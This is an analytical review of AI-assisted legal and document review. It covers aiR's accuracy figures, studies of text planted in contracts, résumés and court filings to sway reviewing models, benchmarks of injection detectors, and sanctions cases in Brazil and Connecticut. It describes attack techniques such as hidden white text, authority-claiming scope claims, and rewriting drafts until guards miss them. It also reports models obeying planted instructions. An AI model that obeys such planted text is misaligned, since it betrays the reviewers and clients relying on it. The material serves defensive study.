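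Keeling and colleagues first excluded the roughly 6% of documents that aiR couldn't process, mostly files with too much text, too little or none. From the rest they drew 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files, both responsive and non-responsive. They based the prompt on the original human reviewers' instructions and tested it on two batches of 50 documents. Two lawyers who had led the original review examined the 16 disagreements in these batches, sided with aiR in 9 of them and explained their decisions. The team used the explanations to revise the prompt, for example to stop aiR from treating certain industry terms as proof of relevance.

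The same two lawyers then judged all 1,600 documents, each taking part of the set, and their decisions became the reference judgment. The prompt had therefore already been adapted to the views of the people who scored it. Under the protocol, the lawyers were not to defer to aiR's predictions or to the earlier human decisions, but it doesn't mention hiding either from them. The published figures imply an overlap of about 0.73 between aiR and the lawyers. That is more than twice the highest overlap between different professional reviewers in the table above, and within the range for the archivist and his own earlier decisions. The documents may have been easier to judge, but the adapted prompt probably also helped. The expert in the later opioid study judged his sample without seeing aiR's output, so that study's recall figure of 88% is more convincing.

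Reviews with similar recall can differ widely in the share of cleared documents that are actually responsive. The published percentages imply that the lawyers considered 559 documents responsive and that aiR missed 90 of them. It cleared 1,046 documents in all, so the elusion rate was 8.6%, compared with about 1.2% in the opioid study. Most of the difference comes from the base rate, which was 35% here and 7.3% in the opioid study. A client told only that aiR finds more than four fifths of responsive documents wouldn't know whether to expect one miss in 12 cleared documents or one in 86.

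The base rate also helps settle a dispute about precision, which was 85% in this study and 29% in the opioid one. Keeling attributes the low figure to the rarity of responsive documents. Cormack and Grossman reply that responsive documents were even rarer in the 2009 email benchmark, at 1.5% or less for each topic, and precision there never fell below 67%. Both are partly right, because the lower base rate explains most of the drop and more frequent false flags explain the rest. In the 1,600-document study, aiR wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless documents. At that rate, and with the same recall, its precision in the opioid collection would have been about 45%. It actually flagged about 17% of the harmless documents there, which a stricter legal standard or a more inclusive cutoff could explain.

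The tool ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, and took about 35 minutes for the 1,600 documents. It did less well at sorting documents by legal issue, and its accuracy varied from issue to issue. Keeling and colleagues also tried it on a separate sample of work papers, which included spreadsheets. After looking at the first results for sorting these by issue, they decided a full check wasn't worthwhile. The 83.9% therefore applies to ordinary emails and attachments with usable text, not to everything the client had to review.

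## Experiments with text planted to mislead the reviewing model

An author can plant four broad kinds of text in a document to mislead a reviewing model. These exploit different weaknesses and need different defences.

| Planted text | What it exploits | Defences that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, which the software extracts but a person looking at the page can't see | The file contains words that the page doesn't show | Comparing the page with the extracted text |
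| A visible instruction to an automated reader | The model receives its own instructions and the document as one stream of text | Detecting the instruction, or marking the document as material that the model should judge and not obey |
| A scope claim, which gives no instruction but asserts that a question is settled or outside the review | The model may defer to a decision that someone claims to have made | Detecting the claim, then checking it with the people who supposedly made the decision |
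| A plain false statement | The model may have nothing but the document to go on | Checking the statement against another source |

The classes overlap, because hidden text can contain an instruction, a scope claim or a false statement. Text can also mislead a model without anyone intending it. Heimann and colleagues point out that a planted note can look exactly like a drafting note that someone forgot to delete. If a real leftover note says that the lawyers settled an issue elsewhere, a model may skip that issue.

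### Does planted text change the verdict?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether planted text changes a model's answers about a contract. Heimann and colleagues planted text in contracts, but they tested only whether detectors flagged it. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of document.

The best source on long documents is *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on rating academic papers, accepting or rejecting résumés, approving code changes and summarising email threads. Each task had 100 artificial documents, ranging from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The most effective planted text claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a conference's organisers or a senior engineer. In the version for academic papers, it also said that the organisers had already made their decision and asked the model to score the paper accordingly.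 Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5.6 gave the result the planted text called for 61% of the time, compared with 8% without it. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the figures were 98% and 10%.

Blunt commands to abandon the task worked less well on the larger models. In the published figures, averaged over the four tasks, the strongest mixture of such commands succeeded in 28% of cases on GPT-4o and 33% on GPT-4.1, while the claim of authority succeeded in 79% and 83%. GPT-5.6 is therefore harder to mislead than its predecessors, but a plausible message still succeeded more often than not. Like a scope claim, the authority message presents the matter as decided, but it also tells the model what to do, so the test doesn't show how well a scope claim would work alone.

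Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested planted text that contained no instruction. They asked two models to rank ten résumés for an IT support job and added one sentence of praise to one résumé. When all ten candidates were equally qualified, the praise raised the résumé by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2. The largest possible average gain was 4.5, since the average starting place among ten is 5.5. With GPT-4o-mini, the praise raised the résumé by only 0.6 places, but an explicit instruction to put the candidate above all others raised it by 2.4.

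Planted instructions still worked when the candidates differed in quality. When half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five, an instruction in a less experienced candidate's résumé raised that candidate by 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2. The gains shrank towards zero as more candidates planted text, because they couldn't all come first. That limit doesn't apply to contract review, where a model judges each contract on its own and can clear all of them. Neither of the two models tested is among the strongest available now.

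A model that resists planted instructions may still accept false information. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn industrial paperwork, such as safety data sheets and shipping manifests, into structured compliance records. Claude Sonnet never followed planted text that told it to do a different task. It followed instructions to leave out required information in 5% of trials, but it put false information into the record in 45%. GPT-4o left out required information in about 63% of trials, a figure inferred from its overall average, and accepted false information in 100%.

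Those rates don't transfer directly to contracts. They combine trials in which the misleading text was in the document with trials in which the researchers added it to the prompt, which a counterparty normally couldn't do. Across all five models, the text succeeded in 57% of trials when it was in the document and 73% when it was in the prompt. In the false-information trials, the planted text stated that a correct entry was wrong and needed changing, which is partly an instruction. Watson and colleagues also scored the results by searching the output for telltale strings, so a model that quoted a false figure to warn about it may have been counted as misled. Their paper calls the Claude model Sonnet 4.6 in one place and Sonnet 5 in another.

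Some high success rates from older studies no longer apply to the most resistant models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which planted instructions pushed acceptance scores for academic papers to nearly 100% in susceptible models, whereas commands to switch tasks had a success rate of zero against Claude Sonnet. Success rates were also fairly low in recent tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages for a user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. All 13 were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average success rate of 19.6% over a different set of models and tasks.

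These agent results probably understate the risk in document review. An attack counted in the competition only if the planted text made the agent do something harmful and conceal it, and developers can train models to recognise harmful actions. That training may not help when planted text makes a reviewing model clear a contract, because clearing contracts is a routine part of its work. The result can also look normal to the user. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 often treated planted instructions in files as a legitimate part of the job, and it still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

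### Eleven guards tested on contracts

A prompt-injection guard is a classifier, usually small and needing little compute, that scores text for injected instructions before the reviewing model reads it. Heimann and colleagues tested eleven guards on 683 commercial contracts from a live contract-review service and the 510 public contracts in CUAD. They first ran the guards on the unaltered contracts and counted every alarm as false.

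Most of the guards read a contract in chunks of 512 tokens and flagged the whole contract if any chunk looked suspicious, so longer contracts are more likely to cause a false alarm. If a guard has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each chunk, it will wrongly flag about 12% of contracts with 13 chunks, the median length in both collections, and about 78% of contracts with 152 chunks, the length of the longest one in CUAD.

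The researchers then inserted nine different instructions, one at a time, into 60 contracts from each collection. All nine concerned service-level commitments, such as guaranteed uptime. Some told an automated reviewer to report that the contract had no such commitments, others told it to leave the topic out, and one only restricted which passage it could cite. For comparison, they also inserted two harmless passages into the same contracts, one an ordinary clause about sending notices and the other a request that automated reviewers include the contract's effective date in their summaries.

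They measured detection by paired AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector scores a contract higher with planted text than without it, counting ties as half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always scores the altered version higher gets 1. Pairing is necessary because many guards' scores depend mostly on the contract. On the private collection, differences between contracts accounted for 98% of the variation in ProtectAI v2's scores, and differences between the inserted passages accounted for none.

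The table gives the false alarms in both collections and the paired AUC on CUAD.

| Detector | Clean private contracts flagged | Clean CUAD contracts flagged | Paired AUC, planted instructions | Paired AUC, harmless passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 0.563 | 0.463 |
| deepset | 91.4% | 100% | 0.588 | 0.567 |
| TestSavant | 78.6% | 78.0% | 0.646 | 0.567 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.6% | 0.519 | 0.500 |
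| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 0.652 | 0.475 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 0.888 | 0.729 |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 0.795 | 0.546 |
| Wolf Defender | 5.0% | 4.1% | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.656 | 0.525 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.506 | 0.479 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0% | 0% | 0.493 | 0.504 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 0.692 |

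DistilBERT and deepset flagged more than 90% of the clean contracts, so a firm using either would have to check nearly everything by hand. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, but its paired AUC was no better than chance. Horizon Labs' guard, whose developers trained it on text planted in documents, had the highest AUC of the eleven tested. However, it also tended to score contracts higher after a harmless insertion, so its AUC partly reflected sensitivity to any change.

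A guard with a good paired AUC can still be unusable, because a lawyer who receives a contract has no clean copy to compare it with. The lawyer needs a fixed threshold that separates altered contracts from clean ones. On the private collection, deepset had a paired AUC of 0.828 but flagged 91% of the clean contracts.

The researchers also wrote five fixed search patterns for well-known command phrases. The patterns caught 22.2% of the planted instructions and wrongly flagged two of the 683 private contracts and none of the CUAD ones. No guard matched the patterns on both detection and false alarms. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, Horizon Labs' guard caught more of the planted instructions (31.5% in CUAD and 38.0% in the private contracts) but raised more false alarms.

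Choosing a guard based on one test would also be risky. When the researchers changed the review question from service levels to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's paired AUC on the private contracts rose from 0.369 to 0.765, while deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631. Results vary with the type of document too. In tests by Liu, Jia and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% to 95% of harmless documents, depending on the task, although both of its versions rarely flagged a clean contract.

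### Why contracts confuse the guards

Guards look for signs of a command, which legitimate contract clauses also contain. To find out which signs mattered, Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences that varied in the action requested, the addressee and how closely the wording resembled legal writing. Most guards flagged harmful instructions barely more often than harmless ones in the same style. The gap was 28 percentage points for Wolf Defender, the best guard, and 98 points for Opus.

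The guards reacted strongly to surface wording. Putting a well-known command phrase in front of a sentence raised three guards' scores by about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard opening phrase from contracts affected ProtectAI v2 almost as much as the command phrase. Seven of the eleven guards gave a sentence a lower score when it addressed an AI system, although contracts rarely have an innocent reason to address one.

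Legal commands don't explain all the false alarms. Replacing "must" with the more legalistic "shall" barely changed most guards' scores. DistilBERT and deepset flagged almost any fragment from the middle of a contract once it reached 16 to 24 tokens, which is shorter than a typical sentence. These two guards were therefore reacting to contract text in general rather than to particular commands.

Surrounding text can also cause guards to miss planted instructions. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four bluntest instructions when given them alone, but only 2% of the cases in which they were placed inside contracts. Instructions worded as contract clauses were even harder to detect. Even without surrounding text, no guard that left most clean contracts unflagged detected more than half of them.

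The guards almost entirely failed to detect scope claims. The three tested stated that lawyers had already approved the relevant terms or that the terms were in a separate letter. None contained a command or mentioned a machine. Apart from the two guards that flag nearly everything, only Prompt Guard 1 flagged any scope claim in isolation, and it flagged only one. When that claim was inside a contract, Prompt Guard 1 flagged it no more often than the harmless passages. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because most guards give scope claims scores similar to those of other clauses.

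### Language models as detectors

A language model can judge what a passage is meant to achieve. Heimann and colleagues prompted two Claude models to consider both the target of an instruction and its effect on the review. Opus 4.8 reached a paired AUC of 1.000 on both CUAD and the private contracts, with no false alarms. The cheaper Haiku 4.5 reached 0.969 on CUAD and 0.982 on the private contracts, but it flagged the harmless request for the effective date about 80% of the time.

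They then combined the two models in a cascade, in which Haiku reads every chunk and Opus checks only those that Haiku flags. This removed Haiku's false alarms, including those on the harmless request, and cost 6.5 times less than using Opus for everything. The cascade caught 90.0% of the planted instructions in the private contracts. A detector can have a near-perfect AUC and still miss some instructions, because AUC measures how often altered contracts score higher than clean ones, not how many altered contracts the detector flags.

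Opus's lack of false alarms is also less certain than it looks. According to the paper, the rates cover every contract in each collection, but Haiku's exact rates of 1.67% and 5.00% can't be shares of 683 and 510 contracts. They do match 1 and 3 contracts out of 60, the number of contracts used for the planted text. If the researchers also ran Opus on only 60 clean contracts from each collection, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.5% by the rule of three, or about 17 of the 683 private contracts.

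In the invented collection of 10,000 documents, planted text in 100 of them raised the number of misses from 20 to 110. Suppose a person reads every document that a detector flags and always finds the problem. A detector that catches 90% of the planted instructions would then reduce the misses to 20 and restore recall to 90%. Horizon Labs' guard, which catches 38%, would leave 72 misses and raise about 100 false alarms. If the planted text had consisted of scope claims instead, most guards would leave all 110 misses.

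Both Claude models caught some scope claims, but Haiku caught more than Opus, which applied too strict a standard. The cascade drops any scope claim that Opus rejects, including ones Haiku caught. A firm worried mainly about scope claims might do better to send Haiku's flags straight to a person and accept the extra false alarms.

Heimann and colleagues, whose employer sells contract review, wrote both the detector's prompt and the main set of planted passages. They have released the passages and prompts, so others can repeat the CUAD part of the study but not the part on private contracts. The test did not include plain false statements or text hidden from human readers.

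### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Whatever its wording, hidden text creates a mismatch between the words that software extracts from a document and the words visible on the page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that looks for this mismatch. It first searches the extracted text for passages similar to ten typical phrases from known attacks. For each match, it makes an image of the part of the page where the passage should be, reads the image with optical character recognition, and reports any suspicious words missing from the result as hidden.

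PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 26 of Murray's artificial test files, which covered many ways of hiding text, and in all 113 real documents he had collected. It correctly ignored six others whose instructions were visible. It raised three alarms, all false, on 3,257 papers accepted for the ICML conference in 2025. The average paper took 68 seconds on a laptop, so 1,000 documents of similar length would take about 19 hours.

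The perfect score on real documents is weak evidence that the tool can detect attacks with new wording. Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for known attack phrases, some of them nearly identical to phrases on the tool's list. He chose the ICML papers because the organisers had reported hidden instructions in some accepted papers, but the tool found none. Authors may have removed the instructions before publication, or the tool may have missed them. The phrase list keeps the tool fast and limits false alarms, but the tool runs its image check only on text that resembles a listed phrase, so it would probably miss a hidden sentence that merely states a false fact.

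In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined real résumés and found that more than 90% of the hidden text was material such as extra skills, without any instruction. They tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two detectors caught 5 and 7 of the 100. The third caught 87, but fewer than 1% of the résumés it flagged contained any hidden text.

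Zhang and colleagues therefore built two detectors that don't need a list of phrases. The first uses fixed rules to find text that would be hard to see, then asks a language model whether someone hid it on purpose. In manual checks, 86% of its flags were correct. The second gives a model both the page images and the extracted text and asks how they differ. 93% of its flags were correct, but it was slower and sometimes reported visible text as hidden. It also timed out on some very long files, such as those over 20 pages. That would be a serious weakness with contracts unless it worked page by page.

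The miss rate of these two detectors is unknown. Both had already flagged all 100 résumés used in the comparison, so it couldn't reveal any misses. Zhang and colleagues read 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had cleared and found no hidden text. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the cleared résumés could still contain it. That is about 1,800 résumés, more than the 878 that at least one detector flagged. The researchers didn't test whether any of the hidden text changed a screening decision.

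A firm can also keep most hidden text from reaching the model, whatever its content, by giving the model only the text that software recognises in an image of the page. This would introduce recognition errors, and it wouldn't stop visible instructions, scope claims or false statements.

### Separating the document from the instructions

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compares filtering out planted text with separating the document from the model's instructions. Barach's open-source tool applies three filters, which remove text that the page doesn't display, standardise unusual characters and delete phrases that look like instructions. The tool then puts the remaining text between markers and tells the model to treat everything between them as data, never as instructions. It also deletes any copies of the markers from the document so an author can't end the data section early.

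Barach tested different combinations on 72 artificial résumés containing planted text.

| Defence | Attacks that changed the result |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting phrases that look like instructions | 61.1% |
| Removing text that the page doesn't display | 33.3% |
| All three filters | 16.7% |
| Separation without filters | 0% |

With all three filters on, 12 of the 72 attacks still worked because their wording didn't match the filter patterns. The zero in the last row is much less informative. Barach screened the résumés with a simple program instead of a language model, and he wrote it to follow instructions outside the markers and ignore everything inside them, so separation was bound to work. He acknowledges that a real model would follow the markers only partly.

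Marking off the document barely helped in a test with a real model. Liu, Jia and colleagues tested several defences on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, against planted text that claimed authority. The text succeeded in 98% of cases on average with no defence, and in 96% when markers set off the document. Training the same model further to ignore planted instructions had reduced success to 1% or less on three tests with short texts, but the rate was still 78% on the long documents. Trying to find and remove the planted passage worked best, lowering the rate to 45%. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because the paper elsewhere implies an undefended rate of 89% for the same model. Markers may work better with larger and newer models, but the study tested the defences only on this one.

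A stronger kind of separation keeps the planted text away from the model that makes the final decision. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that planted text had only a mild effect on one AI peer-review system. It suggests this may be because the system's final reviewing model never receives the planted instruction. But a final model that sees only other models' reports can still repeat their mistakes.

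No method of separating instructions from data stops a scope claim or a false statement from misleading the model, because neither needs the model to follow an instruction. If a contract says that both sides' lawyers have approved the liability terms, the model can treat the sentence purely as data and still conclude that the terms need no review.

### Authors who adapt

Most of these tests used planted text that hadn't been adapted to evade the defence, but Barach wrote a second set of attacks that avoided the phrases his detector searched for. The detector found all 36 attacks in the first set and 32 of 36 in the second. The four it missed were all in plain view, because the detector could recognise signs that text was hidden, whatever the text said. Barach concludes that authors can avoid detection only by leaving the text where a person might see it.

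The dilemma is weaker in contract review because a clause about earlier approval or a side letter looks normal in a contract, whereas a visible message to a screening system looks odd in a résumé. Visible text also carries little risk for the author if the model clears the contract and no person reads it.

Heimann and colleagues had another company's model write a new set of planted passages without seeing the originals. Two guards, PIGuard and ProtectAI v1, did much worse on the new wording, which suggests that they had been recognising particular phrases. But the new passages weren't written to defeat a specific detector. A determined author could run a draft through a publicly available guard or language model and keep rewriting it until it wasn't flagged. Even an attack that works only once in 200 attempts is practical for someone who can test drafts in private. Because a language-model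 detector reads the planted text, an author could also try to sway the detector itself.

Keeping the reviewing model's identity secret may protect a reviewer less than expected. In the agent competition, attacks that had succeeded against the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. Authors can also use automated search to find more effective wording. In tests by Liu, Jia and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the attack success rate for email summaries from 70% to 81%. The search needed access to the model's internal workings, and the text it produces often looks like nonsense to a person. Zhang and colleagues found no text of this kind in real résumés.

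### False statements

A false statement can look exactly like a true one. If a seller writes that an environmental permit runs until 2031 when it expired last year, the sentence contains no command and nothing hidden, so even a perfect detector of instructions would correctly pass it. Scope claims, such as a statement that certain terms are in a side letter, raise a similar difficulty because some of them are true. A detector can find the claim but can't tell from the contract alone whether the letter exists.

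Heimann and colleagues suggest catching false statements by checking each of the model's answers against the passage it cites. This exposes answers that the document doesn't support, but it misses an answer that matches a false passage. For example, a model might report that a supply agreement contains no uptime guarantee and cite an introductory sentence that says so, while a schedule at the back promises 99.9% uptime. A separate search for the actual terms could find the contradiction.

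When the evidence is outside the file, the reviewer needs a second source. Watson and colleagues recommend using several sources that software can compare. For the permit, the second source would be the regulator's own record, because another document from the seller could repeat the false date.

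## Recorded cases of documents written to sway an automated reader

People have also planted text in real documents, and the best records of this come from résumés and court filings. These records give some idea of how often people hide text in these documents, but very little idea of how often the hidden text works.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

Zhang and colleagues worked with hireEZ, a recruitment-software company, to search 196,682 real résumés for hidden text. About 83,000 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,000 or so came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019. The search flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19% of those from the matching product and 0.91% of those from the tracking systems.

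For this count the researchers used the cheaper of their two detectors, which applies fixed rules before calling a language model. The rules pick out text smaller than 4 points, text almost the same colour as its background, and text that leaves hardly any visible mark on the page. Only about 2% of résumés reach the model, GPT-5, so a check costs about a hundredth of a cent. The other detector, which compares page images with the extracted text, costs 134 times as much.

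To validate the detectors, the researchers ran both on 62,029 résumés from the matching product and read some of the results. They confirmed a flag only if the text was where the detector had reported it, was hard to see, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by a person | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cheaper detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
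| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Typical false flags were decorative text in the colour of the page and fragments of watermarks left by conversion software.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector must have missed some hidden text. But in this validation set it also raised about 110 false flags, compared with 41 known misses. Its count is too low only if about 70 or more of the 61,151 résumés that neither detector flagged also contain hidden text. That would be about one in 900, so a sample of 100 would usually include none. About 1% is a reasonable estimate, but the true figure could be slightly lower.

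### Few of the résumés contained instructions

Only 9.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching product, and 4.3% of those from the tracking systems, contained what the researchers classed as an instruction, rather than just skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. That is about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400. Most of these combined several tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions and then to recommend the applicant. A few instead had a false sign of progress, such as "Approved to move to the next step", which is close to a scope claim because it presents the decision as already made.

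Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models was common, probably to appear in more keyword searches. The 1% therefore includes everyone who hid text for any kind of software, and far fewer wrote instructions that only a language model could follow.

In the tracking systems, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and returned to its earlier range in the second half of 2025, at 0.67%. In the matching product, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The study's abstract says hidden text has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, which fits the 2024 rise in the tracking systems but not the later declines.

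The share of résumés with hidden text fell in the matching product, but their number kept growing because total applications grew faster than the share fell. An employer therefore has more of them to deal with. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm's alert to clients by Bush and Gray, repeats the 1% figure and describes it as growing, which is misleading if it refers to the share.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the share fell because applicants became more afraid of being caught. Applicants may also have found ways to hide text from the detector, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

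### Two lawyers fined in Brazil

In May 2026, a labour judge in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding instructions to AI in a claim against a farm, using white text on a white background. Their client, a machine operator, wanted unpaid overtime and other benefits. According to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, the instructions were to contest the claim superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command the AI received.

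Contesting a claim is the defendant's job, so the wording of the planted text fits software used by the farm's lawyers better than software used by the court. The judge thought it could have misled either, leading to a weak defence or a compromised draft judgment. The case is therefore relevant to private document review as well as to courts.

The court's drafting tool, Galileu, reportedly raised an alert and blocked the text. The judge then changed the font colour to reveal it, according to Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026). This one success does not show how often Galileu misses such text.

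The text probably made no difference to the case. The farm never answered the claim, according to TecnoAndroid's *Prompt injection in tribunale*, so there was no defence to weaken. The judge found no concrete harm to the proceedings and awarded the worker part of what he asked for.

The lawyers denied trying to manipulate the judge or his staff. TARDE's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* reports their statement that they had only wanted to protect their client from the AI. That is hard to accept, because an instruction not to challenge the documents helps the party that filed them. In October they were still contesting the fine.

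It is less clear who planted the text. One of the lawyers said she was a former partner of the other, worked in different areas of law and had not had access to the file before the judgment. The state bar suspended both for 30 days. It later lifted her suspension after a technical check failed to confirm that she had handled the electronic file, according to Volný's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI*, a brief Czech report. It could also be hard to tell who hid text in a data room contract, which may have passed through several companies and law firms before a buyer's software finds the text.

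### A litigant sanctioned in Connecticut

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination (*Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*). In July 2026, he filed papers containing white text in 3-point type. The text, reproduced in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, instructed any AI model reading the filing to make its output agree with the filing.

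A Connecticut court found hidden prompt-injection text in Elliott's filings without using a detector, because the filings had more white space than Elliott's earlier ones. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., wrote that the court doesn't use AI to review filings. He denied the motion after reading a printed copy, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*. The hidden text therefore could not have worked, and the case is not evidence of whether a model would have followed it.

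Elliott called the text an audit to find out whether software was reading the filings. But Elliott could have tested that with a harmless phrase for the software to repeat, and instead used the text to ask for a favourable result. After the court warned against concealing text, Elliott did it again, and on the morning of the hearing filed another hidden message hoping that nobody could see it. Elliott described the later messages as jokes, but Spader didn't find the explanation credible. In August he took away Elliott's right to file electronically but let the case continue on paper.

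404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about planted text, replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was a single informal test, and 404 Media did not compare the result with one from a copy without the planted text. A model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of what influenced that answer, particularly when the question mentions planted text.

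### Other penalties, and the reasons for them

Brazilian courts have punished several other attempts since May. The table compares some of them with the two cases above.

| Court | What the hidden text was for | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Labour court, Parauapebas | A superficial response to the claim | Fine of R$84,250 (about US$16,000), or 10% of the value of the claim |
| Labour court, São Paulo | A draft judgment rejecting the claim | Fine of ten minimum wages |
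| Superior Court of Justice | Not reported; it was in a municipality's appeal | Fine of 10% of the value of the case |
| Supreme Federal Court, September | A successful appeal | Fine of two minimum wages |
| Supreme Federal Court, around 1 October | Unclear; it read "deny all GPT commands" | Fine of R$5,000 |
| Superior Court, Connecticut | Output that agreed with the filing | Loss of electronic filing |

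Most of the additional details about Brazil come from *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (Estado de Minas, 2026), an article that also promotes a company's detection tool. Separate reports support the two Supreme Federal Court cases. *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) confirms the R$5,000 fine. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that the lawyer in the September case admitted planting the text and blamed "anguish". The judge in charge of that case said he doesn't use AI to write his votes.

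The judges in both Parauapebas and Connecticut punished the attempt even though it had failed. Spader compared hidden instructions to a private message to the judge, which the other side can't see or answer. Connecticut's new court rule on AI didn't cover the case, because it requires people to verify what an AI tool produces and Elliott had tampered with what a tool would read. Berman (2026) explains in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* that Spader therefore relied on the court's general power to protect its proceedings. In a technical note, CIJMG (2026), a Brazilian court body, makes a similar distinction, treating the citation of a case that an AI invented as negligence and the planting of a hidden command as deliberate fraud.

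The penalties don't always fall on the person who stood to gain. The Parauapebas judge fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, half the maximum. He didn't punish the client, who he decided had played no part, although the client would have received most of the benefit if the text had worked.

Lawyers who plant text to sway an automated reader risk their licences. In American courts, doing so would probably break their duties of honesty to the court and fairness to opponents. Bush and Gray point out that these professional duties don't bind a business that plants such text in a letter or contract. The business could still be liable for fraud or unfair competition, depending on the circumstances, but someone would first have to find the text and show who put it there.

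### Why the record contains mostly failures

Cases usually become known because someone notices the planted text, and the text often stops working once noticed. If it works, the model gives the result that the person who planted it wanted, and nobody has a reason to look for it.

Recorded cases can make planted text look less effective than it is if failed attempts are discovered more often than successful ones. Suppose people plant text in 1,000 documents and it works in 200 of them. If someone later discovers 30% of the failures but only 2% of the successes, the record will contain 240 failures and 4 successes. The recorded success rate will be less than 2%, when the true rate is 20%. Collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

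In May, a group of lawyers told Brazil's Superior Court of Justice about 11 criminal cases that it had already decided and that showed signs of hidden commands, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026). The court said that its AI system has safeguards that stop such commands from taking effect. No public evidence shows that the hidden text affected any of the 11 decisions. Running the same software on each file with and without the hidden text would show whether the text changed the software's output, but not how much the judges had relied on the software.

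The number of recorded cases also depends on how hard people look for them. Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026) reports that the same court opened an inquiry in May and began recording attempts in the case files. More Brazilian cases followed, but that doesn't prove that more lawyers were planting text, or that Brazilian lawyers do it more than lawyers elsewhere. A court would have no cases to report if it had no detector and its staff read on screen without noticing odd spacing.

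Cases in research papers are also hard to count. In July 2025, preprints (papers posted before formal review) were reported to contain hidden instructions meant to win favourable reviews from AI tools. Zhang and colleagues describe such reports as largely anecdotal. Authors can also remove the text before publication, which may be why Murray's tool found none in the conference papers it searched. Counting only published versions may therefore miss text that was there when the reviewers read the papers.

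Searching a whole collection avoids part of this bias, because it doesn't depend on someone suspecting a particular document. The résumé study and the Superior Court of Justice both searched this way. Bonin (2026), in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, reports that the court scanned nearly 6 million documents. Software flagged 116, and people confirmed hidden commands in 40. Neither search measured whether the text had swayed an automated reader. Both looked for hidden text, so they would have missed a visible scope claim or a false statement.

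### What this means for contracts and bank files

The court's 40 documents amount to about one in 150,000. Hidden instructions were about 100 times as common in the résumés, at one in 1,400. The two searches used different methods, and many of the court documents may have come from people with no reason to plant anything, so the exact ratio means little. Still, the gap suggests that a rate found in one kind of document may not hold for another.

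None of the cases above comes from due diligence, contract negotiation or bank compliance. Bush and Gray warn that a business could plant text to make the other side's review software overlook a problem, but they don't cite a case of this happening. Because a successful attempt would probably go unnoticed, the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

It is hard to guess whether planted text is more common in contracts or in résumés. An applicant caught hiding a list of skills may lose one job opportunity, while a seller caught hiding text in a contract could lose the sale and face a fraud claim, and the buyer will keep the file for years. But one overlooked clause in a large sale can be worth far more than a job interview.

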